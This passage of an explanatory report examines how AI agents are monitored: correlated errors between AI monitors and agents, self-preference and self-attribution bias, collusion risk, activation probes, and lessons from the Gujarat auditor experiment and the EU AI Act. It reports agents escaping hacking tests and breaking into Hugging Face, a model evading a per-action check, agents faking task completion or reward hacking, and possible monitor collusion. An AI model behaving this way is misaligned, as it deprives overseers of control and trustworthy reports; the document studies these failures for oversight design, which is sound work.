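The pilot also went out of date quickly. It covered the period up to 16 March, and METR released the public report on 19 May. OpenAI's agents had started leaving one another messages on 12 May, too late for the pilot to cover. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment that covers the monitoring of internal agents, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating problems. Even with quarterly reports, the two months between the first messages and the break-in could have fallen between one report and the next, so the escalation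 route may matter more than the reports.

Evaluators have also begun to specify what they would check. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that a company make specific claims about its monitoring for outsiders to test. The first is that monitors run wherever the company uses its models internally. That claim would have been false for OpenAI in June, because its monitors covered nearly all internal coding work but not the hacking tests from which the agents escaped.

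## When the monitor is also an AI model

A company can run an AI monitor on every trace, as the evaluators want, and still miss many bad ones if the monitor makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the kitchen appliance shop's monitoring team reports to the finance director, earns no bonus from refunds and can switch the refund agent off. Its AI monitor, however, runs on the same model as the agent. The agent asks a supervisor to approve a £180 refund, and she answers, "Leave it with me". The agent treats this as approval and pays. The monitor reads the trace, also treats her reply as approval and passes the run.

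A monitor from another supplier might do no better. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists what two AI systems can have in common, including training data, a parent model, the supplier's training methods, and the software and instructions around the model. Changing supplier removes only some of this overlap, because suppliers typically train on much of the same public text.

### Models that favour their own answers

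Researchers noticed this problem when they began using language models as judges to grade other models' answers. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that such judges largely agreed with people but had several biases, including a preference for their own answers, according to *Who Judges Matters* (2026). A year later, Panickssery and colleagues showed that models could recognise text they had written and tended to prefer it. Wataoka and colleagues suggested that this happens because models give higher marks to text they find predictable, and a model's own text is predictable to it.

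A model that prefers its own answer may simply have written the best one. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. They took 620 medical questions from practising American physicians and had eight models from four suppliers answer each one. Every model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank from its own model with the average rank from the other seven.

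All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 2.94 places for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the other models' answers, but the judges as a group also ranked its answers first most often, so much of that high ranking was probably deserved. The two Qwen models usually ranked their own answers near the bottom, though higher than the other judges did.

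Neither hiding the names nor dropping the scoring criteria did much to reduce the bias. On a subset of the questions, the gap was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Without the scoring criteria, it was 1.26 places. Judges also favoured the two answers from their own supplier's models by 1.27 places, but that figure includes each judge's own answer, so it doesn't show whether a sibling model would make a fairer monitor.

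Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so a judge that disagreed with the other seven may sometimes have been right. Ranking eight medical answers also differs from reading an agent's trace. A preference for familiar prose should affect a monitor less when it checks whether a supervisor approved a payment than when it judges whether the agent's excuse was reasonable.

### Judging an action as its own

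Many coding agents review their own work in the same conversation in which they did it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how this affects the judgement of ten models. They kept the action the same and changed only where it appeared. In one version, the model rated an action it had apparently just taken. In the other, it rated the action when it appeared in a user message in a new conversation.

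In a coding test, the model wrote a fix for a real software fault and then rated it, and automatic tests showed whether the fix worked. When the model rated fixes in a new conversation, it scored a working fix above a failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated the fix in the reply after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in a single reply. The model inflated its ratings of bad fixes more than those of good ones, which is especially harmful in a monitor because it makes bad fixes harder to catch.

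In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. In another test, this bias toward its own actions made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction. Giving a model more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

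Telling the model that it had written the code had almost no effect. The bias came from the layout of the conversation, so it is easy to fix by giving the trace to the monitor in a new conversation. OpenAI's monitor probably avoids most of this bias because it reads the company's agents' traces after the session has ended. A shop that had its refund agent check its own payment at the end of each chat to save money would not avoid the bias.

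A company may also easily miss the bias if it tests its self-checking agent on stored examples, because the bias was much weaker when models rated other models' work. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and had little evidence from long runs, so the size of the effect in a two-hour coding session is uncertain.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

A new conversation doesn't help if the monitor misunderstands the same things as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually more options, they chose the same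 wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed on more of their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A company that chooses the best available models for both its agent and its monitor is therefore more likely to get two that make the same mistakes.

Two papers from 2026 also found that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 questions. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

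In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how independent the judgements of a panel of models are. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority's label counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

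The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

By the same formula, adding more judges of this kind would never bring the panel above about 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best single model scored 84.2% and the panel's majority 77.7%. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

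A monitoring team, though, would do better to send a trace to a person whenever any monitor flags it than to go by majority vote. In the test of Colombian law, a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right and the best single model got 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Someone taking an exam wouldn't know which model to believe, but a monitoring team can get at least part of that benefit by having a person check the flagged traces. Under this rule, an extra monitor can only add to the number of bad traces caught, but it also produces more false alarms.

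### What a second monitor adds

If two monitors each miss a share *p* of bad traces and their misses have a correlation *r*, the share that both miss is:

*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. When *p* is 10%, 1% of bad traces get past both monitors if *r* is 0, and 5.5% do if *r* is 0.5. The table applies the formula to 1,000 bad traces, of which the first monitor misses 100.

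| Correlation between the monitors' misses | Bad traces that both miss | Of the 100 that the first misses, the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.28 | 35 | 65 |
| 0.39 | 45 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

The correlation of 0.39 is Kohli's average. The 0.28 comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana's *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), where they had 15 openly available models judge whether claims were true and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. Neither figure comes from monitors reading agents' traces, where the correlation could be higher or lower. Even at these values, a second monitor is well worth having because it catches more than half of what the first one misses, though a manager who assumed the two monitors' misses were independent would expect it to catch 90%.

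Choosing the second monitor from a different model family, as companies are often advised to do, changed little in tests by Gorbett and colleagues. They covered 498 combinations of model pair and dataset, using two methods of reading a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one method, pairing across families lowered the correlation between models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

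The family matters so little partly because accuracy matters so much. When the two monitors miss different shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula becomes:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose a monitor misses 5% of bad traces. If an organisation adds an older monitor that misses 20%, and the two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.3, about 3.6% of bad traces get past both. If it instead adds a second monitor that also misses 5%, about 3.1% get past both, even with a correlation of 0.6. The more similar pair does better here because the second monitor is much more accurate than the older one.

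Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. The shop could ask each monitor whether a supervisor had approved a refund and, in a separate conversation, whether the agent had paid without approval. A monitor that answers yes to both must be wrong on one of them, and if two monitors both do this on the same trace, they share a mistake. After correcting for models' tendency to answer yes, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers, depending on the dataset. It can't expose a mistake that is consistent across both questions. Two monitors that both misread a supervisor's "Leave it with me" as approval would answer yes to the first question and no to the second, as they would if she had approved the refund.

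### Measuring independence instead of assuming it

Ghanem, a cybersecurity researcher, argues that companies should measure whether a monitor is independent of the system it checks. Software review standards define a reviewer as independent if they have their own methods, managers and budget. These conditions are useful because a reviewer who meets them usually fails on different cases from the builder. But a reviewer can meet all three and still fail on the same cases as the builder if both rely on the same model.

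The proposed measure is the monitor's miss rate on the refund agent's bad traces divided by its miss rate on bad traces from elsewhere. If the monitor misses 30% of the agent's bad traces but only 10% of those that people wrote as tests, the ratio is 3, and the monitor seems to share the agent's blind spots. A ratio of 1 means the monitor and the agent are independent. The shop should calculate the ratio separately for each kind of fault and again whenever either model changes.

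This ratio is a better guide than the supplier's name, but it is harder to calculate than it sounds. Somebody has to find the agent's bad traces by other means to know that the monitor missed 30% of them. The agent's real mistakes may also be subtler than the planted ones, which would raise the ratio even if the monitor had nothing in common with the agent. One way to check this is to run an unrelated monitor on both sets. If it also misses 30% of the real mistakes and 10% of the planted ones, the real ones are probably just harder to spot.

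Ghanem argues that fixed, rule-based checks can restore much of the lost independence. The shop could write a rule that checks every refund above £100 against the log of supervisors' approvals. It would flag the £180 payment every time, because it doesn't depend on how a language model interprets "Leave it with me". It would also cost almost nothing to run on every refund.

But such a rule is an independent check only on the faults it covers. It can't check whether the agent told a customer the truth about her warranty, or whether the shop wrote the right rule. If the rule covers refunds but the shop forgot store credit, a £150 credit issued without approval will pass. For this reason Ghanem keeps people in charge of deciding what the system should do, answering for its results and stopping it.

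The main claim of *Builder, Defender, Breaker* is that AI systems which build, defend and test software fail together. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis, and the paper contains no experiment. The closest evidence it cites is about AI-written programs. Ron and colleagues had coding agents write 48 versions of the same program and found that many failed in the same places, mostly where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Taking a majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues found that a vote among five versions achieved less than half of the improvement that would have been possible if the versions had failed independently. Variety among models therefore helps a good deal, but shared failures limit the benefit.

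The incidents at OpenAI suggest limits to the argument about fixed checks. The first alert about the agents that later broke into Hugging Face came from a cybersecurity tool monitoring the network, not from a model reading their reasoning. The responders saw the alert but let the run continue, so the independent evidence didn't help. OpenAI's long-running model also avoided triggering an automatic check that considered one action at a time, though anyone reading the whole trace would have noticed what it was doing. Fixed checks work best where an action leaves a record that the agent can't change, as a payment does, and where the rule is simple enough to state completely. For other actions, the monitoring team still needs a person or model to read the trace.

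Human reviewers can also lose their independence from the monitor. Ghanem points to research in which people relied less on a machine's answer when they had to form their own view before seeing it. A monitoring team could hide the AI monitor's severity ratings until reviewers have recorded their own. If reviewers see only flagged traces, though, they already know that the monitor flagged each one, so the team should mix in some traces that the monitor passed.

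### Should the strongest model watch its own kind?

When OpenAI chose GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor its internal coding agents, critics immediately objected because the agents were built on the same model, OpenAI's latest. If that model ever began to scheme, it might not report a copy of itself. A company monitors its agents because it doesn't fully trust them, so it seems odd to use a monitor that deserves no more trust.

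OpenAI's staff agreed that collusion was a risk they needed to measure, but they thought the strongest models should do most of the monitoring for now. The misbehaviour they saw came mainly from agents that were obsessed with completing a task or appearing to complete it. They said several monitors, including older models, read every trace.

The objection combines two possible failures. A monitor might recognise its own model and deliberately cover up for it, or it might innocently make the same mistake as the agent. There is little evidence so far of deliberate cover-ups. OpenAI found no scheming in its first five months of monitoring, although a monitor that covered for its copies would have produced the same result. There is much more evidence of shared mistakes. Khullar and colleagues point out that ordinary leniency can look like collusion from the outside, so a company that has ruled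 out scheming could still have a monitor that shares its agent's mistakes.

Good evidence also supports OpenAI's reply. Gorbett and colleagues compared ways to find false claims that two models had both accepted. More accurate readings of the models worked better than a detector designed specifically for shared errors, and the researchers concluded that a stronger reader is the best way to find a weak reader's shared errors. A weak monitor may also flag good work that it can't recognise as correct, for example when an old monitor is watching a new coding agent. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge can't recognise a correct answer to a question it gets wrong.

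It is reasonable to use several monitors, with a strong one to catch the subtle cases and an older or unrelated one to give some protection if the strong one is compromised. But older models from the same company probably share much of its training data, and a small model trained on a newer one's output may inherit its faults. A competitor's model would differ more, but the company would have to let it read confidential code.

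A second monitor could also double the number of false alarms that people have to review. To decide whether the extra work is worthwhile, OpenAI would need to count the bad traces that only the older models caught. If there were none in a year, the older models would add little beyond protection against possible collusion.

### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Most AI monitors read what an agent writes and does. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, are building monitors that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on work likely to improve safety within 18 months. For years before that, the team had mainly tried to explain neural networks completely.

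Newer models can do more thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, a monitor that reads only text will miss more, whichever model it runs on. Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

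*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic built one such tool. One model turns a set of activations into a written description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry real information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which Claude believed it was taking a test but did not mention it, so a monitor that read only the trace would have had no direct sign of this belief.

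The tool gives the monitoring team a new kind of evidence, but it isn't a fully independent monitor because both of its models start as copies of the model they read. Training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so a fluent description may still be wrong. The researchers used other methods to confirm their main findings.

Gorbett and colleagues provide the best measurement of whether reading activations makes a monitor more independent. They compared models' written answers with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a verdict from the activations. Two models both accepted 13.3% of false claims in their written answers and 9.1% according to the probes. The probes did better because they made fewer mistakes overall, since the correlation between the errors did not fall (0.25 for the written answers and 0.28 for the probes).

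Probes can still be very useful, since they take little computing power and measure something the agent doesn't put into words. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating, and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. A shop that rents its agent's model over the internet usually can't see the activations. It would have to rely on the supplier to run the probes and to report faults in its own model.

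### Guardian agents

Companies that don't want to build their own AI monitor can buy one. The research firm Gartner calls such products "guardian agents", which its *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* defines as AI designed to monitor other AI. Gartner expects them first to check whether an AI system's output is accurate, then to observe how the system works and explain what it does, and finally to shut down systems that misbehave. Gartner predicts that by 2029 they will disrupt security operations and monitoring by people.

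Gartner argues that companies will soon have too many agents for people to watch, and financial regulators accept AI that monitors AI for the same reason. That is a good reason to want a guardian agent, but Gartner gives no test results to show that one works. In Vaid's experiments, the AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, which is some independent evidence that a model can be very good at catching a precisely defined fault. A commercial product monitoring a refund desk would have to catch much vaguer faults.

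Gartner suggests starting with processes that need oversight but are not critical to the business. That would give the shop time to test a product on its own traces. The shop should ask which model the guardian runs on and whether the seller will announce a change, since an unannounced update could put the guardian and the refund agent on the same model. It could then plant unapproved refunds among a week's traces and count how many the guardian flags. Twenty planted refunds would be too few, because a guardian that caught them all could still plausibly miss as many as 14% of such cases. The shop would need about 300 catches in a row to be reasonably sure that the miss rate was below 1%.

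## The Gujarat experiment on auditor independence

The best test of how much a reviewer's independence matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Economists changed who chose and paid the auditors of some factories but not others, then had engineers measure the pollution again to see which auditors had told the truth. The failures at JPMorgan and OpenAI don't allow this comparison, because nobody knows what the same reviewers would have done under another arrangement.

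### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. The scheme had safeguards on paper. For example, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report.

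In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit. Most were textile plants, which cost roughly 40,000 rupees to audit properly. Many auditors were therefore probably making up some of their readings. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly looked at them.

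### What the economists changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The economists randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010 and differed from the old one in four ways:

- The economists assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
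- Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also took surprise measurements at some plants under the old system, so the economists could compare auditors' honesty in the two groups.

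| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 240 | 233 |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Chance |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |

The pattern of false readings under the old system suggests that auditors misreported deliberately. They reported dust from boiler chimneys above the legal limit in only 7% of readings, while the engineers found it above the limit in 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers'. A plant with a reading just under the limit avoids a penalty and probably attracts less attention than one with a very low reading.

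About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the economists capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

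The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor.

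### Why an experiment is better evidence than a comparison of companies

If a survey linked separate monitoring teams to fewer or more failures of AI agents, it would be hard to tell whether the teams caused the difference, as with DORA's findings on approval boards. Companies with such teams might be more careful in general, or the teams might be finding failures that other companies miss.

The Gujarat experiment avoids these problems. Plants were assigned to the new system at random, so the two groups were similar at the start, and the economists could check the auditors' reports against the engineers' independent measurements.

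Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one. So the new system changed how firms reported, and didn't just attract more honest ones. The estimate is less certain when the economists compare the firms' readings directly with the engineers', because they had far fewer such pairs.

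### How much of the effect came from independence

The experiment's main weakness for anyone designing a monitoring team is that it changed several things at once. Random assignment and central payment made the auditors more independent of the plants. The repeat measurements and the accuracy bonus were forms of supervision that could have been used even with auditors chosen by the plants. The higher fee gave auditors enough money to do the job. The experiment had too few plants to test each change separately.

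Auditors under the new system reported higher pollution in the first year, before the accuracy bonus existed. When the bonus began, their readings jumped by another 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, while readings under the old system showed no such jump. The economists did not randomise the bonus, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the jump.

Under the old system, in which plants chose and paid their auditors, auditors reported more accurately when engineers had recently remeasured one of the plants they audited. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that checking a reviewer's work helps even when the reviewer isn't independent.

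The higher fee alone probably wouldn't have helped much. Taking the samples and having a laboratory analyse them cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping the work, but the new fee was only about 21,000 rupees above the old average. Without supervision, an auditor could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing figures.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence for combining independence, supervision and adequate funding, but much weaker evidence for independence alone. Of the five parts of independence described earlier, it mainly changed the auditors' incentives. For example, it gave them no power to shut a plant.

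Gujarat's later reforms could have shown what happens when nobody double-checks the auditors' measurements. *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, an announcement by J-PAL, a research centre involved in the study, said the state's new guidelines required both random assignment and double-checking. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which supported the evaluation, found that random assignment and fixed fees had begun in 2015, but that officials were only reading the auditors' reports and nobody was yet repeating measurements at the plants. The brief gives no figures on whether the auditors stayed honest.

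India has since adopted part of the Gujarat design nationwide. Rules issued by its Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment of environmental auditors and bar those with a financial interest in the project, but leave the fees to later guidelines. Random assignment may have spread more easily than repeat measurements because software can do it, while repeat measurements need staff and laboratories every year.

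### Who pays and who has visited before

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009, mostly for foreign brands that wanted to know whether their suppliers used child labour, blocked fire exits or underpaid workers. The average audit reported 6.5 violations. The researchers compared audits of the same factory at different times and accounted for how often auditors had already visited.

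| Circumstance of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The longest-serving auditor had more years at the company | More, but by a shrinking amount |
| Someone on the team had a graduate degree | No clear difference |

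The effect of who paid looks small compared with the results from Gujarat, though the two studies measured different things. The factories also had less influence over their auditors than the Gujarat plants did. The buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually couldn't pick a lenient auditor. This fits the idea that who chooses the reviewer matters at least as much as who pays, but doesn't prove it.

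Training made a surprisingly large difference. A team whose best-trained member had taken seven more courses reported about one more violation per audit, compared with the 0.6 associated with a change in who paid the auditor.

Short and colleagues' evidence is weaker than the experiment's because nobody assigned the payers or auditors at random, although the company said it chose auditors mainly for their languages and availability. Nobody inspected the factories a second time either, so the researchers know how many violations the auditors reported but not how many there were.

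### When familiarity helps

The finding about earlier visits suggests that companies should rotate their reviewers, but research on financial auditors gives reasons for caution. Carcello and colleagues compared companies that regulators had cited for fraudulent reporting between 1990 and 2001 with companies they had not cited. Fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's relationship with a client, and the study found no sign that it became more likely after many years. A new auditor may not know the business well enough to notice when something is wrong.

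But careful companies may also keep their auditors for longer. *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research* shows that long auditor relationships differ from short ones from the start, in ways that also affect audit quality. We can therefore learn little about the effect of time itself by comparing the two.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, studied what happens when American rules force an audit firm to replace the partner in charge. Their data covered 3,300 companies and 2,385 such changes, according to CPA Practice Advisor. They found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little benefit from bringing in a new one. Audits took more hours after a change, presumably because the new partner had to learn about the client.

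Familiarity may do more harm where fewer outsiders are watching. Research summarised in the University of Kentucky's *Have you kept your auditor too long* found that audit quality stayed high in long relationships with public companies but declined in those with private ones. An internal monitoring team resembles the private case, since hardly anyone outside the company sees its work.

These studies are good evidence that long relationships needn't weaken an audit, but only modest evidence that familiarity improves detection. Familiarity probably helps more with reading agents' traces than with checking fire exits. For example, a reviewer who knows about the kitchen appliance shop's harmless Friday-night "pending" message is more likely to notice one that isn't harmless. The shop could keep a reviewer on the refund agent for a year or two and have somebody new to the agent reread a sample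 of the cases.

### Choices for a team that monitors agents

These findings come from other fields, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. The auditors in these studies were outside firms inspecting factories and accounts, whereas most people who read agents' traces work for the company that runs the agents.

The shop should pay for monitoring from a central budget, because a customer service director who paid for it could cut it when it became inconvenient. The budget also has to cover all the work. A manager who funds only 40 of the 200 hours needed to read 3,000 traces will get either 600 careful readings or 3,000 careless ones. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that an outside audit may be no different from a self-assessment if the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and limits what happens afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors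 of AI companies disclose their financial ties, and that the industry urgently look for ways to pay them that make them less dependent on the companies. Auditors can also depend on companies for things other than money, as METR depends on their goodwill.

An agent's builders shouldn't select the traces for review. Software can draw the sample and assign cases to reviewers at random, so that builders can't ask for the reviewer who is easiest to persuade. Reviewers also have an advantage over the auditors in Gujarat, where plants knew the dates of visits and could switch on their pollution controls for the day. An agent can leave a trace of every run, so reviewers can sample from any day.

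A second person could reread a random 20% of the cases that a reviewer has closed, without seeing the first verdict. If the reviewer wrongly closes one case, there is a 20% chance that the second person rereads it. If the reviewer wrongly closes ten, the chance that the second person rereads at least one is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Rechecking is therefore much more likely to expose a habit of wrongly closing cases than to catch a single mistake.

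The engineers in Gujarat could measure the waste water again, but a second reader of a trace can only offer another opinion. The monitoring team should therefore also compare verdicts with the log of supervisors' approvals or with planted traces where possible.

Paying the monitoring team a bonus for every flagged trace would produce false alarms, and paying one for a short queue would produce missed cases. Gujarat's bonus rewarded auditors for readings that agreed with the repeat measurements. A monitoring team could similarly score reviewers on both the bad cases they passed and the good ones they flagged. The score would need to cover many cases, because a reviewer who sees three serious failures a year could score perfectly or terribly by luck.

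Accurate findings may change little if the builders face no consequences. In Gujarat, only the plants that risked closure cleaned up. Inspecting plants more often improved compliance modestly and at a high cost, according to a summary of the research grant on Grantome. If the shop's monitors correctly report 50 unauthorised refunds a month and nobody restricts the agent, paying them to read twice as many traces will probably lengthen the report without reducing the refunds.

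## What governments require: the EU AI Act and the White House accord

Governments have required less of companies that run AI agents than a court required of Gujarat's factories, which it ordered to pay for audits. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, obliges companies to monitor some agents but lets the people who built an agent do the monitoring. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six American AI companies promised to have an internal team check their monitoring, but they face no penalty if they don't.

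### Who must monitor a high-risk system

The AI Act's monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for selecting job applicants. The Act divides them between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act with this summer's changes marked.

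Suppose the kitchen appliance shop opens an office in Dublin and rents a hiring agent from a software company. The agent reads applications, ranks the candidates and invites the best ones to an interview. The software company is the provider and the shop is the deployer. Under Article 26, the shop must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need
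- monitor how the agent works, following the provider's instructions
- keep the logs that the agent generates automatically, if the shop controls them, for at least six months
- suspend use, and tell the provider and the national authority, if it has reason to think the agent endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights
- report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the authority

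Suppose a fifth of the applicants are over 50 and as well qualified as the rest, but none of them is among the agent's top 20 candidates. This would happen by chance only about 1% of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself 20 times). The shop will notice only if somebody compares age groups. Once the shop has reason to suspect discrimination, it has to stop using the agent, even if that leaves jobs unfilled.

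Article 72 requires the provider to carry out post-market monitoring. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Some of these data come from deployers. If 50 employers use the same hiring agent, each may see only a few older candidates rejected, but the provider could see the pattern across all of them if the employers share their results.

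Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. This could matter a good deal for a hiring agent, since many applicants now write their applications with AI, and models tend to rate their own text more highly. A provider that learns its system caused a serious incident normally has at most 15 days to report it to the authorities.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice odd behaviour, override its output and halt it with a stop button or something similar.

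### Competence and authority without separation

None of these articles requires a monitoring team separate from the builders. Article 26 explicitly lets deployers decide how to organise their own staff and resources for oversight. The shop could give the job to the recruitment manager who chose the hiring agent and whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly. She seems to meet the requirement if she is competent, trained and allowed to overrule the agent. Article 72 assigns post-market monitoring to the builder itself, the company that made the system and sells it.

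The Act does require independence elsewhere. Some high-risk systems need approval before release from a notified body, an outside assessor that must be independent of the provider. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical traits, two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The provider of a hiring agent does its own assessment before release, and one overseer may be enough afterwards.

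There are two reasons not to require a separate monitoring team in every organisation. Many companies that use high-risk systems are small, and a firm with twelve employees could hardly set one up. Dividing the duties between provider and deployer also creates some independence when a company rents its agent. A shop that rents a hiring agent doesn't lose sales if the agent gets a bad reputation, so it has less reason to excuse a fault than the software company that provides it. But the shop may have cut two recruiters' jobs when it began using the agent, which gives it its own reason to excuse faults.

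This independence disappears if the shop builds the hiring agent itself. The shop is then both provider and deployer, and the people who built the agent could write the monitoring instructions, follow them, and decide whether the results are worrying enough to suspend it.

### Which agents the duties cover

An agent's risk category under the Act depends mainly on what the company uses it for. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including recruitment, managing workers, education, and decisions about people's credit. The table applies the list to some of the agents discussed so far and a few others.

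| Agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring agent that ranks applicants | Yes | Annex III lists the selection of job applicants |
| Agent that only books interview rooms | Probably not | It performs a narrow procedural task |
| Agent that rates warehouse staff | Yes | Annex III lists the evaluation of workers |
| Bank's agent that decides on personal loans | Yes | Annex III lists checks on people's creditworthiness |
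| The shop's refund agent | No | Annex III does not list refunds |
| Internal coding agent | No | Annex III does not list software development |

Customer-facing and internal agents can both be high-risk, but most customer service agents are not. Article 26 would not cover Klarna's assistant for handling refunds and returns, but it would cover an agent that decided which Klarna customers could borrow. The Act treats banks that comply with existing financial rules on internal governance as meeting its monitoring duty, so a bank could presumably give the monitoring to its model risk team.

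The refund agent is subject to one duty, which is that customers must be able to tell they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Cobalt, a law firm, points out that the Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 despite the delay to other parts. But a shop could meet this duty without ever reading the agent's traces, and no part of the high-risk regime would require anyone to find the £180 refund that the agent paid without approval.

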